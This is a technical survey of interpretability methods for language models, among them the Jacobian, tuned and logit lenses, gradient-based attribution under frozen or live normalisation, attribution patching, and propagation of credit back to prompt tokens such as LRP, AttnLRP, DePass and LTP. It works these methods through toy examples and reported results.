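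Yan and colleagues instead treat the regression as the ideal and the Jacobian lens's departure from it as a bias. In Qwen3-8B, this bias and the error from using a linear map at all both grew with distance from the final layer, which they give as the reason the lens fails in early layers. If Nanda is right, part of what they call bias makes the lens useful. One could test this directly by fitting an ordinary regression to the same final states, including those at later positions, and comparing it with the Jacobian lens on hidden concepts. The tuned lens differs from that regression because it fits the next-token probabilities rather than the final state.

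Future positions can't be the whole reason the Jacobian lens beats the tuned lens. On Nanda's reading, the Jacobian lens without future positions still does slightly better than the logit lens, which does better than the tuned lens at finding hidden concepts.

### Where the Jacobian lens goes wrong

The lens is useful only in part of the model. In Sonnet 4.5, coherent content appears at about 38% of the depth, and the next-token prediction replaces it at about 92%. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the first third of the model lacks content that the model could put into words, or whether the lens misses such content because the average slopes are too crude.

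Newer versions try to improve the early readings. *U-Space* (2026) tests Blank and colleagues' R-Lens, which changes the backward pass so that errors accumulate less from layer to layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues use the J++-lens, which averages the slopes separately for eight clusters of activations and gives more weight to clusters that produce sensible readings. Those weights come from tasks with known intermediate steps, so the J++-lens, unlike the original, needs labelled examples.

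The lens is also limited by its vocabulary. It has one direction per token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and a concept without a one-token name may not show up at all. A reading is only a list, so if it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can't tell how the model relates them. The researchers can't make sense of some readings in the useful layers and don't know whether these are noise or content they fail to recognise.

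Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and to show others that are not there. He thinks these errors matter more for interventions than for reading. Removing an imprecise direction removes only part of the concept, and adding one also adds whatever error it contains. He considers the lens good for forming hypotheses about what a model is doing, but weaker for confirming them.

An intervention can work without the correction for earlier layers. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) took 25 cases in which Minerva-7B, an Italian model with 32 layers, went along with a falsehood in the prompt even though the correct answer appeared in its Jacobian readings. When they removed the direction of the false answer in layers 19 to 29, the model gave the correct answer in 11 of the cases. Removing a random direction corrected none. The false answer's plain unembedding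 direction worked as well as its direction from the Jacobian lens. Barez and colleagues, by contrast, write that the logit lens and the tuned lens are largely useless for interventions.

Those layers lie between about 60% and 90% of the model's depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the logit lens begins to find the same concepts as the Jacobian lens at roughly this depth, so the result fits the larger study. Davide and Collovà also trained a simple classifier on the stream at layer 10 that detected true statements with 77% accuracy, but removing its direction corrected none of the answers. Information that an observer can extract from a state may therefore not affect what the model says next.

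### Agreement at the final layer

At the final state, all three lenses give the model's own output. The logit lens does so by definition. A tuned lens could only match it, since leaving the final state unchanged already reduces the divergence from the model's output to zero. For the third lens, the derivative of the final state with respect to itself is the identity matrix at the same position and zero at every other. Averaging over positions therefore makes $J_L$ a multiple of the identity, and the normalisation removes the scale factor. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the published code sums over the later positions instead of averaging, which gives the identity itself.

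Gurnee and colleagues found that the lenses converge in the last few layers of Sonnet 4.5. The three sets of token directions became nearly parallel, the divergence between the readings fell to zero, and the top tokens almost always matched. The default lens in their work on this model stops at the state before the last block, because including that block sometimes made the readings noisier. At that state, the lens equals the logit lens, and its map omits the last block's contribution.

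The choice of lens therefore doesn't affect how a final logit divides among components. It matters only for earlier states. The logit lens shows what the readout would produce if applied directly to such a state, the tuned lens estimates what the model will predict, and the Jacobian lens shows which words the state tends to promote across many contexts.

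## What do gradients measure at the final layer?

The Jacobian lens averages slopes over many prompts, while gradient-based attribution uses the slopes from one prompt and one output, such as the logit of "Paris". The gradient for a vector is the list of that output's slopes with respect to each number in the vector. Ordinary training software can compute the gradients for every vector in a model in one backward pass. Gradient × activation scores a component by multiplying each number it wrote by the corresponding slope and adding up the products.

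Only the readout lies between the final state and the logit, so we can work out the logit's gradient with respect to that state by hand. This gradient depends on whether the backward pass treats the divisor $\sigma$ as a constant (a frozen scale) or as a function of the state (a live scale).

### Frozen and live scales

In a model with RMSNorm, the logit is $z_t=w_t\cdot r/\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is a constant, the logit is linear in $r$ and its gradient is $w_t/\sigma$. Gradient × activation for component $i$ is then

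$$\frac{w_t}{\sigma}\cdot c_i=\mathrm{DLA}_{i,t}.$$

With a frozen scale, gradient × activation therefore equals DLA, but only if we take the gradient at the final state. The gradient at a component's own output, partway through the model, also includes that output's influence on later layers.

With a live scale, the quotient rule adds a second term:

$$\nabla_r z_t=\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(w_t-\frac{w_t\cdot r}{d\,\sigma^2}\,r\right).$$

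If we ignore the stabilising constant $\epsilon$, then $d\sigma^2=r\cdot r$, and the bracket is $w_t$ without its part along the final state. Multiplying by a component's output gives

$$G_{i,t}=\nabla_r z_t\cdot c_i=\mathrm{DLA}_{i,t}-\alpha_i z_t,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the component's share of the final state's length. The DLA scores add up to $z_t$ and the shares add up to one, so the live scores add up to zero.

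There is a shorter proof. Multiplying the final state by any positive number $\lambda$ multiplies $\sigma$ by the same number, so $z_t(\lambda r)=z_t(r)$. Differentiating both sides at $\lambda=1$ gives

$$0=\nabla_r z_t\cdot r=\sum_i\nabla_r z_t\cdot c_i.$$

The same argument applies to logit differences and probabilities, which also depend only on the normalised state.

In the toy model with the final state $(4,4)$, the live scores for "Paris" are 0.125 for the embedding, 0.25 for the head and −0.375 for the MLP. These are the contributions of the components' perpendicular parts, which we found earlier by splitting each vector. Each score is a rate of change, so if the head's output grew by 1%, the logit of "Paris" would rise by about 0.0025.

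"London" is a more extreme case because its unembedding row, $(1,1)$, points in the same direction as the final state. Its logit is already as high as the normalisation allows, so the live gradient is zero. Every component's live score is therefore zero too, although the logit is 2 and the DLA scores are 0.25, 1 and 0.75.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved the corresponding result for LayerNorm with the stabilising constant included. Translated to RMSNorm, with $\rho$ for the root mean square of the final state, it reads

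$$\sum_i G_{i,t}=\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+\rho^2}\,z_t.$$

With $\epsilon=0.00001$, the sum in the toy model is about 0.000002. Adding the same constant to every entry of the state also leaves LayerNorm's output unchanged, and the gradient formula in *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) removes the gradient's component in that direction.

### Is a sum of zero a defect?

Ali and colleagues think a contribution that only rescales the residual stream should get credit, because they want the scores to add up to the output. They restore this sum by treating the normalization divisor as a constant in the backward pass, which takes one extra function call. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) argue in *READ* that such a contribution should get no credit, because it leaves the logit unchanged.

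Their model, VideoMamba, classifies videos and is not a transformer, but its blocks also add to a residual stream that the classifier reads through a normalisation. They found that the live gradient removes 32–44% of the readout direction. *Observable Propagation* (2023), by contrast, approximates the gradient through LayerNorm by rescaling the readout vector, on the grounds that the projections barely change the vector's length.

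These positions are compatible if the 32–44% refers to length. Removing a component with 44% of a vector's length leaves a perpendicular remainder with 90% of the length. But $w_t\cdot r$ depends only on the part of the readout vector along the final state, so the live gradient can keep most of that vector's length and still account for none of the logit.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes decomposition methods, which divide the logit, from plain gradients, which explain its derivative. That distinction seems right here, and it means that a sum of zero is a defect only if we wanted to divide the logit.

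### Integrated gradients depend on a tiny constant

Integrated gradients seem to offer both a live scale and scores with the right sum. The method averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual state, and the scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the two ends. The usual baseline is a vector of zeros. At the final state, the straight path from zero scales all the components up together:

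$$\mathrm{IG}_{i,t}=\int_0^1\nabla z_t(a\,r)\cdot c_i\,da.$$

Halving the final state doubles the live gradient, because the same small change then turns the state through a larger angle. At the point $ar$, the live score is therefore about $G_{i,t}/a$. The integral of $1/a$ from zero is infinite, and only $\epsilon$ keeps the result finite. Working through the integral gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_{i,t}\approx\mathrm{DLA}_{i,t}+(L-1)\,G_{i,t},\qquad L=\operatorname{asinh}\!\left(\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\epsilon}}\right).$$

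Since the live scores add up to almost zero, these scores add up to the logit whatever the value of $L$. But the individual scores depend on $L$, and therefore on $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.00001$ in the toy model, $L$ is 7.84, and the scores are about 1.35 for the embedding, 3.46 for the head and −1.81 for the MLP. With $\epsilon=0.000001$, they become 1.50, 3.75 and −2.25. The two models give the same logits to several decimal places, so the difference in scores doesn't reflect a difference in their behaviour.

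The integral is also hard to compute. In the toy model with $\epsilon=0.00001$, the logit reaches 99% of its final value in the first 0.6% of the path and then hardly changes. If we approximate the integral with 50 evenly spaced steps, we miss most of this rise, so the scores are about 0.74, 1.49 and −2.19, which sum to 0.04 instead of 3.

A different baseline avoids the problem at zero but changes what the scores explain. If the baseline is the average state, which Nguyen uses, the scores explain only the difference from the output at that average. *LIG* (2026), which applies integrated gradients inside layers, considers two baselines, zero and a token's own input. With the second, a token's contribution to itself is zero by construction.

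*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* has a more principled baseline available, the mask token, because its model learned during training to treat masked tokens as missing information and fill them in. Ordinary language models, which predict one token after another, have no equivalent. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly because an analyst who doesn't already know the right explanation has no criterion for choosing the baseline.

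Trędowicz and colleagues change the path instead, averaging the gradient over the segment that each block adds. In their model, the median block moves the stream by 23.8% of its length and the first block moves it by 97%, so the gradient at the final state is a poor guide to what early blocks did. With their path, a block's total is the change in the logit-lens reading, by the same argument that makes IG-Lens telescope. This total doesn't depend noticeably on $\epsilon$, but it does depend on the order in which the components write.

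### Estimating a replacement

Attribution patching, the gradient approximation to activation patching described earlier, estimates the effect of replacing a component's output $c_i$ with another vector $c_i^*$ as $\nabla z_t\cdot(c_i^*-c_i)$. If $c_i^*$ is zero, the estimate is minus gradient × activation. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla for a 1,024-token prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching each pair.

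The choice between a frozen and a live scale also affects gradients. The table compares the two estimates with the actual change in the logit of "Paris" when we alter the toy model's final state.

| Change to the final state | Actual change | Live estimate | Frozen estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the embedding | −0.17 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| Remove the head | −0.76 | −0.25 | −1.75 |
| Remove the MLP | +0.09 | +0.375 | −0.75 |
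| Replace the head's (3, 1) with (1, 2) | −0.64 | −0.375 | −0.75 |

The live scale is better for the three removals, but not for the replacement, where the frozen scale is better. The replacement changes the final state's direction but changes its length by only 5%, so treating the divisor as constant is nearly correct. Removing the head, by contrast, shortens the state by 44%.

Kramár and colleagues analysed this geometry for a model consisting only of a normalisation, measuring each estimate's distance from the true normalised vector. Freezing helps when the old and new states have the same length and, with some unusual exceptions, when the angle between them is more than 60 degrees. It mostly hurts when the two states are close together. They conclude that freezing is generally unhelpful for replacing a single head or neuron, which changes little of the stream, but probably helpful for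 replacing the whole stream at some layer. Neel Nanda had recommended it for such large replacements. The analysis is convincing as geometry, but they did not test it on a language model.

Kramár and colleagues note that direct effects need no fast approximation, because calculating them exactly takes little compute. Attribution patching is useful for total effects, where the gradient has to pass through all the later layers.

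### Errors from the later layers

Kramár and colleagues found two ways in which attribution patching can miss an important component. One is saturation. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and its attention score for the first is 6 higher than for the second. The first position then gets 99.8% of the attention. If a replacement makes the first position's score 6 lower than the second's, its share falls to 0.2%. But attribution patching uses the slope at the starting point, which is almost zero, so it predicts a fall of only 3 percentage points.

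The other source of error is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 1.0 on the output and an indirect effect of −0.9 through later layers, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. In two of the worst estimates for Pythia-12B, the direct effects were 5 and 12 times as large as the total effects.

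The paper's improved method, AtP\*, addresses both problems. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from there on. To disrupt cancellation, it runs the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero, and averages the absolute values of the results. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to choose candidates and then testing the top ones with real replacements. They checked how well the method ranks components, but not the size of its estimates.

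Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured those sizes for plain attribution patching. They approximated the error by the next term of the Taylor series, which captures how the slope itself changes along the replacement $\delta=c_i^*-c_i$:

$$\Delta z_t\approx\nabla z_t\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. One extra backward pass is enough to compute the added term. For the replacement in the toy model, it improves the live estimate from −0.375 to −0.63, almost exactly the true value.

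In real models, most of this error comes from how the later parts of the network respond. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the whole network with the curvature of a neuron's own activation function and found almost no correlation (0.04). Corrections based on the neuron alone made the estimates worse.

They also tested a version that splits the replacement into five smaller steps. The table shows the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

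| Model and task | Attribution patching | With second-order term | With five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, "John and Mary" | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, "John and Mary" | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53% | 51% | 49% |

The correction works very well when the prompts differ by a name. It barely helps on factual recall, where a random token replaced a word, so a curved approximation cannot replace a real intervention there. Even on the easier task, plain attribution patching can badly misjudge a head. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

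### Interactions that hide a component

Even an accurate estimate of the effect of replacing one component can understate that component's importance if other components compensate. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a firing squad. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner, preventing either shot alone would not save him, although the two shots together cause his death.

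They found this pattern in attention. Suppose a head gives half its attention to each of two positions that contain the same information. If we suppress the score of one, the softmax moves its weight to the other and the head's output stays the same. With $s_j$ for the attention weight on position $j$, $a_j$ for the score before the softmax, and $g_j$ for the slope of the logit with respect to the weight, the gradient is

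$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k).$$

If all the positions with substantial weight are equally useful, the differences $g_j-g_k$ are zero, and so is the gradient. The divisor in each normalisation also changes, which compensates in a similar way.

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward pass in three places:

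- It recomputes the attention softmax at a temperature of 2, which spreads the weights more evenly. Positions with different information then enter the sum, and the gradient no longer vanishes.
- It freezes the divisor of every normalisation.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If a query is $4x$ and a key is $5x$, then at $x=3$ their product is 180, but gradient × activation gives 360 because it counts the change in $x$ once through each factor.

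Edin and colleagues checked the attention effect in cases that met their criteria for compensation, which they found in every input. Suppressing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of suppressing each one separately. The modified gradient was closer to this joint effect than the ordinary gradient was.

They then used GIM to select the connections that matter for a task. The test keeps a growing share of a model's connections, replaces the rest with activations from another prompt, and averages how much of the original logit difference remains. Across eleven combinations of model and task, GIM scored 2.13 on average, against 1.56 for the best version with integrated gradients and 0.93 for ordinary gradients. (Scores can exceed 1 because leaving out harmful connections can raise the logit difference above the full model's.) On a second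 measure, which doesn't distinguish helpful connections from harmful ones, GIM did only about as well as integrated gradients.

Tests on prompt tokens that removed one modification at a time gave more mixed results. Without the frozen scale, the score for Llama-3.2-1B on a set of yes/no questions fell from 0.69 to 0.36. In Qwen-2.5-3B, removing the frozen scale left that score the same or higher on all six datasets, although a companion measure got worse on five. Removing the new softmax rule, the paper's main contribution, usually made the least difference.

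Of GIM's changes, only the frozen scale applies to the readout, because the attention weights and most of the multiplications come before the final state. GIM's score for the connection from a component to the logits is therefore the DLA of the component's original output minus the DLA of its replacement, both computed with the original divisor.

GIM poorly estimates the effect of replacing a single head. Zhang and Wang found it significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. For GPT-2 on the "John and Mary" task, its error was 55%, compared with 18% for plain attribution patching. They note that GIM was designed for a different purpose, and the results don't conflict. GIM is meant to estimate the effect of changing many interacting parts together, so it should overstate the effect of changing one part while the others can still compensate.

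This may also explain why freezing the scale helps in the connection test, even though Kramár and colleagues advise against it for single heads. The test replaces most of the model at once, and the resulting state probably has a similar length to the original but a very different direction. Their geometric argument supports freezing the scale in that case.

### Choosing a score

"Gradient × activation" therefore doesn't fully specify a method unless we also state whether the scale is frozen or live. We have to freeze the scale to measure the share of a logit that a component supplied, and keep it live to measure local sensitivity. In the toy model, the head gets 1.75 of the 3 with a frozen scale and 0.25 with a live one. To measure the effect of a replacement, we also have to specify the replacement. Swapping the head's output for $(1,2)$ lowers the logit by 0.64, compared with estimates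 of 0.375 with a live scale and 0.75 with a frozen one.

Integrated gradients from a zero baseline are hard to recommend at the final layer. Their scores have the right sum, but their sizes depend on a constant that has almost no effect on the model's predictions.

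## How is credit traced back to the words of the prompt?

DLA credits components at the last position, but someone who asks why a model chose "is" over "are" usually wants to know which words of the prompt were responsible. Splitting a head's score by source position doesn't reliably identify those words, because the vector at a position can also hold information from other words.

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured this mixing in models that fill in blanks in a text. In a typical attention layer, well below half of a position's new vector came from other positions. But even small shares add up over many layers. If a fifth of each vector came from other positions in every layer, only about 7% of its original content would remain after 12 layers. Attention weights are an unreliable measure of the mixing because other parts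 of each layer also affect it, as *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) points out.

### From the verb back to its subject

The prompt "The key to the cabinets" should continue with "is", because the subject is "key", but the nearer noun, "cabinets", is plural. In a toy example, the model has two attention layers and one MLP neuron, and we consider only the words "key", "to" and "cabinets". Every vector has two numbers, and every normalisation divisor is one. The first number measures support for "is" over "are", so the lead of "is" equals the first number of the final state. The embeddings are $(4,0)$ for "key", $(0,2)$ for "to" and $(-2,0)$ for "cabinets".

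1. In the first layer, the head at "to" puts half its attention on "key" and half on "to" itself. It copies what it reads, so it writes $(2,1)$, and the stream at "to" becomes $(2,3)$. The other two positions don't change.
2. In the second layer, the head at "cabinets" puts three quarters of its attention on "to" and one quarter on "key". It writes $(2.5,2.25)$.
3. The neuron at "cabinets" reads the first number of the stream, which is now 0.5. It is active only when this number is positive, and it writes twice the number, $(1,0)$.

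The final state is $(1.5,2.25)$, so "is" leads by 1.5. DLA gives −2 to the embedding of "cabinets", 2.5 to the head and 1 to the MLP. If we split the head's score by source position, 1.5 comes from "to" and 1 from "key". The preposition therefore appears to contribute most to the singular verb, although its embedding favours neither verb.

Tracing the 1.5 back one more step corrects this. The first number at "to" was 2 when the second head read it, and all of that came from "key" in the first layer. The 1.5 should therefore be credited to "key", which brings its total through attention to 2.5.

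### Forwards or backwards through a frozen model

In a real model, heads also multiply what they read by matrices, and the attention weights and divisors depend on the input. If we freeze those weights and divisors at their recorded values, each attention layer becomes linear. With $r_{\ell,i}$ for the stream at position $i$ after block $\ell$, and leaving out biases,

$$r_{\ell,i}=r_{\ell-1,i}+\sum_{j\le i}T^{\ell}_{ij}\,r_{\ell-1,j}+m_{\ell,i}.$$

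The matrix $T^{\ell}_{ij}$ carries information from position $j$ to position $i$. It combines each head's attention weight, value matrix and output matrix with the frozen normalisation. The last term, $m_{\ell,i}$, is the MLP's output.

If we set aside the MLPs, we get the same score for a word whether we carry its vector forward to the final state or carry the unembedding row $w$ back to the word. The Jacobian lens does the latter with average slopes. In the toy model, the row for "is" minus the row for "are" is $(1,0)$. Carrying this back through the second layer gives $(0.75,0)$ at "to" and $(0.25,0)$ at "key". The first layer passes half of the vector at "to" back to "key", which brings the total there to $(0.625,0)$. The dot product of this total with the embedding of "key" is 2.5, as before.

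The methods differ mainly in how they handle the MLPs and in whether they freeze the attention weights.

### ALTI-Logit

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, first split the logit by layer and source position. With $n$ for the last position, the contribution that attention layer $\ell$ draws from position $j$ is

$$D_{\ell,j}=\frac{w\cdot T^{\ell}_{nj}\,r_{\ell-1,j}}{\sigma}.$$

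They then estimate how much of each position's vector came from each word. For every layer, they build a matrix $C^{\ell}$ whose entries give the share of position $i$'s vector that came from position $j$. The shares in each row add up to one. Multiplying the matrices of all earlier layers traces these shares back to the prompt, so the credit of word $s$ through attention is

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_j D_{\ell,j}\,M^{\ell-1}_{js},\qquad M^{\ell-1}=C^{\ell-1}\cdots C^{1}.$$

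In the toy model, the vector at "to" is $(2,3)$ after the first layer, of which $(2,0)$ came from "key" and $(0,3)$ from "to". If we measure size by adding up the entries, the shares are 40% for "key" and 60% for "to". ALTI-Logit would then give "key" 0.6 of the 1.5 that the head drew from this position, and "to" the other 0.9.

The exact trace gave all 1.5 to "key". The results differ because the mixing shares describe the whole vector, while only its first number affects the choice between "is" and "are". ALTI-Logit uses the same shares whichever tokens we compare, so it can credit a word that supplied much of a vector but nothing relevant to the prediction.

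ALTI-Logit can still find the subject in a real model. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small gave "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a logit difference of 3.1. ALTI-Logit traced this preference to "report", even though the plural noun "Impressionists" is next to the verb.

ALTI-Logit does not trace each MLP's contribution back to the words of the prompt. This matters for subject-verb agreement, because Ferrando and colleagues found a neuron in layer 12 that raises the scores of singular verbs relative to plural ones when the subject is singular. The method measures how much this neuron contributed but cannot show which word activated it.

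### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is older than the transformer. It starts with the logit and passes it back one layer at a time, so that each layer's scores add up to the same total. At a linear step that computes $y_j=\sum_i x_iW_{ij}$, each input receives credit in proportion to what it supplied:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iW_{ij}}{y_j}\,R_j.$$

An activation function has one input and one output, so the input receives all the credit. To extend LRP to transformers, Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants. They prove that without this step, the credit entering an attention head can differ from the credit leaving it. Under a centring assumption, the difference depends on how the attention scores vary with the head's input vectors.

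LRP doesn't need a separate program, because Arras and colleagues prove that freezing the right quantities and computing gradient × activation gives the same scores. For an activation function $g$ with input $s$, the frozen quantity is the ratio $g(s)/s$. They note that early versions of LRP for transformers didn't pass credit through the MLPs' activation functions.

In the toy model, the neuron contributed 1 to the lead, and its input of 0.5 was the sum of 2.5 from the head and −2 from the embedding of "cabinets". LRP therefore assigns 5 to the head and −4 to "cabinets". Adding the direct contributions brings the totals to 7.5 for "key" and −6 for "cabinets", which sum to the lead of 1.5.

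LRP's score for "cabinets" is exactly right if we keep the attention weights fixed. Without the embedding of "cabinets", the neuron's input would be 2.5, and the lead would rise by 6, to 7.5. The score for "key" is too large. Without "key", the neuron's input would be −2, so the neuron would switch off and the lead would fall by 3.5, to −2. That drop is less than half of what the score implies. The error arises because LRP treats the neuron as a fixed multiplier, which works only while the neuron stays on.

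Biases also receive part of the credit. Arras and colleagues point out that the words' scores add up to exactly the logit only if all the model's biases are zero.

### AttnLRP

If the attention weights are frozen, a word gets no credit for affecting where a head attends. "Cabinets" might supply the query that made the second head attend to the word "to", but LRP would then give it no credit for that. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the normalisation divisors constant but passes credit through the attention weights as well.

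A head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector. AttnLRP splits the product's credit equally between the two, which is also the Shapley split if the baseline is zero. It splits credit between queries and keys in the same way. GIM, the modified gradient method described earlier, halves gradients at products for a similar reason.

Credit for the attention weights must then pass through the softmax. If $a_j$ is the score for position $j$ before the softmax, $s_j$ the resulting weight and $R_j$ the credit of that weight, the rule is

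$$R(a_j)=a_j\Big(R_j-s_j\sum_k R_k\Big).$$

This rule is gradient × activation applied to the softmax, and it does not preserve the total credit. Achtibat and colleagues defend it by pointing out that a softmax gives positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. They treat this as a built-in bias that should absorb some of the credit, and report that most alternatives that preserve the total can be numerically unstable.

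If we ignore the neuron, the second head contributes 2.5 to the lead in the toy model. AttnLRP assigns half of this, 1.25, to the attention weights. The other half goes to the vectors the head read, with 0.75 for "to" and 0.5 for "key". In the first layer, the method halves the 0.75 again, so 0.375 reaches "key" through "to". In total, "key" receives 0.875 for its content, compared with 2.5 when the weights are frozen.

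The second head's attention weights received 1.25 of the credit. Suppose the scores before the softmax are 1.10 for "to" and 0 for "key", which give weights of three quarters and one quarter. The softmax rule passes back −0.21 and the built-in bias absorbs the other 1.46, so most of the credit for the attention weights never reaches a word. The credit passed back is negative because "to" has a first number of 2 and "key" has 4, so more attention to "to" would reduce the lead.

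*Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers also ignore positional encoding, the information about word order. Because they leave out the credit due to a word's position, their totals are wrong.

The backward pass also gives a score to every neuron it passes through. For a prompt about where ice bears live, Achtibat and colleagues used these scores to find a neuron in the small model Phi-1.5 that responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. The amplification alone may have caused the change, so this experiment is weak evidence about the accuracy of the scores.

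### DePass

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traces the words forwards through the model. It divides the vector at each position into one part per word of the prompt. At the start, each embedding belongs entirely to its own word. It then runs all the parts through the model with the recorded attention weights and divisors. The final state is the sum of its parts, so each word's score is the dot product of its part with the unembedding row.

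In the toy model, this matches the exact trace as far as the second head. The parts at "cabinets" are then $(2.5,0)$ for "key", $(0,2.25)$ for "to" and $(-2,0)$ for "cabinets".

DePass freezes each neuron's activation too and divides its output among the words. If neuron $k$ reads the stream along direction $f_k$, and $p_s$ is the part that belongs to word $s$, the word's share is

$$\frac{e^{f_k\cdot p_s}}{\sum_{s'}e^{f_k\cdot p_{s'}}}.$$

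For the toy neuron, the exponents are 2.5, 0 and −2, and the shares are 91.5%, 7.5% and 1.0%.

| Method | "key" | "to" | "cabinets" | MLP | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source positions only | 1 | 1.5 | −2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| ALTI-Logit | 1.6 | 0.9 | −2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| LRP | 7.5 | 0 | −6 | – | 1.5 |
| DePass | 3.41 | 0.08 | −1.99 | – | 1.5 |

DePass comes close to the true effect of removing "key", which is 3.5, but misses most of the effect of "cabinets", which is −6. Its shares are always positive, so "cabinets" receives a little credit for a neuron it was suppressing. LRP makes the opposite errors in this example.

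Any shares that add up to one would give the exact sum that Hong and colleagues present as a sign of faithfulness. Using a softmax to set the shares is a convention, and it could work badly for long prompts. Suppose one word among 1,000 supplies a neuron's whole input of 2.5 and the others supply nothing. The formula gives that word only 1.2% of the neuron's output and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999. Larger inputs would reduce the problem.

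Carrying whole vectors lets the analyst stop at any layer and project the parts onto any direction. Hong and colleagues did this with a classifier for detecting untruthful statements, to find which words in a prompt triggered it. The parts can also represent heads or neurons instead of words.

### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, carry the unembedding row backwards instead. At each layer and position, their method (LTP) computes a vector $q_{\ell,j}$ that describes which direction in the stream would raise the target's logit. For the part of attention that moves content, the update is

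$$q_{\ell-1,j}=q_{\ell,j}+\mu_V\sum_{i\ge j}(T^{\ell}_{ij})^{\top}q_{\ell,i}.$$

A word's score is the dot product of its embedding with $q_{0,j}$. Similarly, a component's score is the dot product of its output with $q$. Unlike DLA, this score includes the component's influence through later layers.

Two similar terms carry the vector back through the queries and keys, with weights $\mu_Q$ and $\mu_K$. The three weights add up to one, and the defaults are a half for content and a quarter each for queries and keys. In many current models, each MLP neuron multiplies a gate by a second number computed from the same input. LTP traces both factors, giving each a weight of a half. When tracing one factor, it holds the other fixed. On the gate's path, it also replaces the activation function with a fixed multiplier, as LRP does.

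With the default weights, these formulas amount to AttnLRP's rules. AttnLRP splits credit equally between attention weights and values, then splits the attention weights' share equally between queries and keys. Values therefore get half the credit, and queries and keys get a quarter each, as in LTP. LTP also takes its softmax step from AttnLRP. In the toy model without the neuron, both methods give "key" a credit of 0.875 for its content. Setting $\mu_V$ to one instead gives the frozen attention of Ali and colleagues.

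Jantsch and colleagues found that the best weights depend on what is being scored. Giving content (values and the second MLP factor) 50–70% of the credit worked best for scoring words, but only about 20% worked best for scoring heads and neurons. They settled on 50% for both. This suggests that the weights are a tuning choice rather than a single division of credit built into the model.

LTP's scores for the prompt's words don't add up to the logit, because the softmax's built-in bias absorbs some of the credit. Jantsch and colleagues call this loss small, at about 2.3% per layer, but it accumulates across layers. On 200 factual prompts, the normalised gap between the words' total score and the logit was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for ordinary gradient × activation. If the gap is relative to the logit, as the measure's name suggests, the words received only about a quarter of the logit. AttnLRP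 should have a similar loss, since it uses the same softmax rule.

### Assumptions and costs

| Method | Held constant | Do the shares sum to the logit? | Treatment of MLPs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | Attention weights, divisors | Yes, counting MLPs and biases | One total per MLP, not traced to words | Two forward passes |
| LRP | Attention weights, divisors | Yes, counting biases | Credit passes back in proportion to inputs | One forward, one backward pass |
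| AttnLRP | Divisors | Only if the softmax's built-in bias counts too | As in LRP, with credit halved at products | One forward, one backward pass |
| DePass | Attention weights, divisors, neuron activations | Yes | A softmax divides each neuron's output among words | A forward pass with one vector per word at every position |
| LTP | Divisors and, on each path, the other factors | No | Credit passes through both factors of each neuron | One forward, one backward pass |

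The number of passes can be misleading, because DePass carries many more vectors. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, that means up to a million vectors in each layer instead of 1,000. Hong and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal because the computations can run in parallel, but Jantsch and colleagues found DePass much slower than LTP. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DePass took 14.9 seconds on a set of short factual prompts and LTP took 5.0. On questions about longer passages, DePass took 5,452 seconds and LTP took 129, with similar peak memory.

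A method's speed also depends on how it is implemented. Arras and colleagues computed AttnLRP as a modified gradient × activation. Their version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software, which applies a separate rule at every layer.

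## What do components in the last layers do to the prediction?

DLA is most informative near the end of a model, because few later layers can respond to what a component writes there. Researchers have combined DLA with the logit lens and ablation to determine what particular heads and neurons in the last layers do. Most of the detailed work is on GPT-2, a family of models from 2019 with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and studies of newer models have confirmed only some of the findings.

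### Heads that suppress repetition

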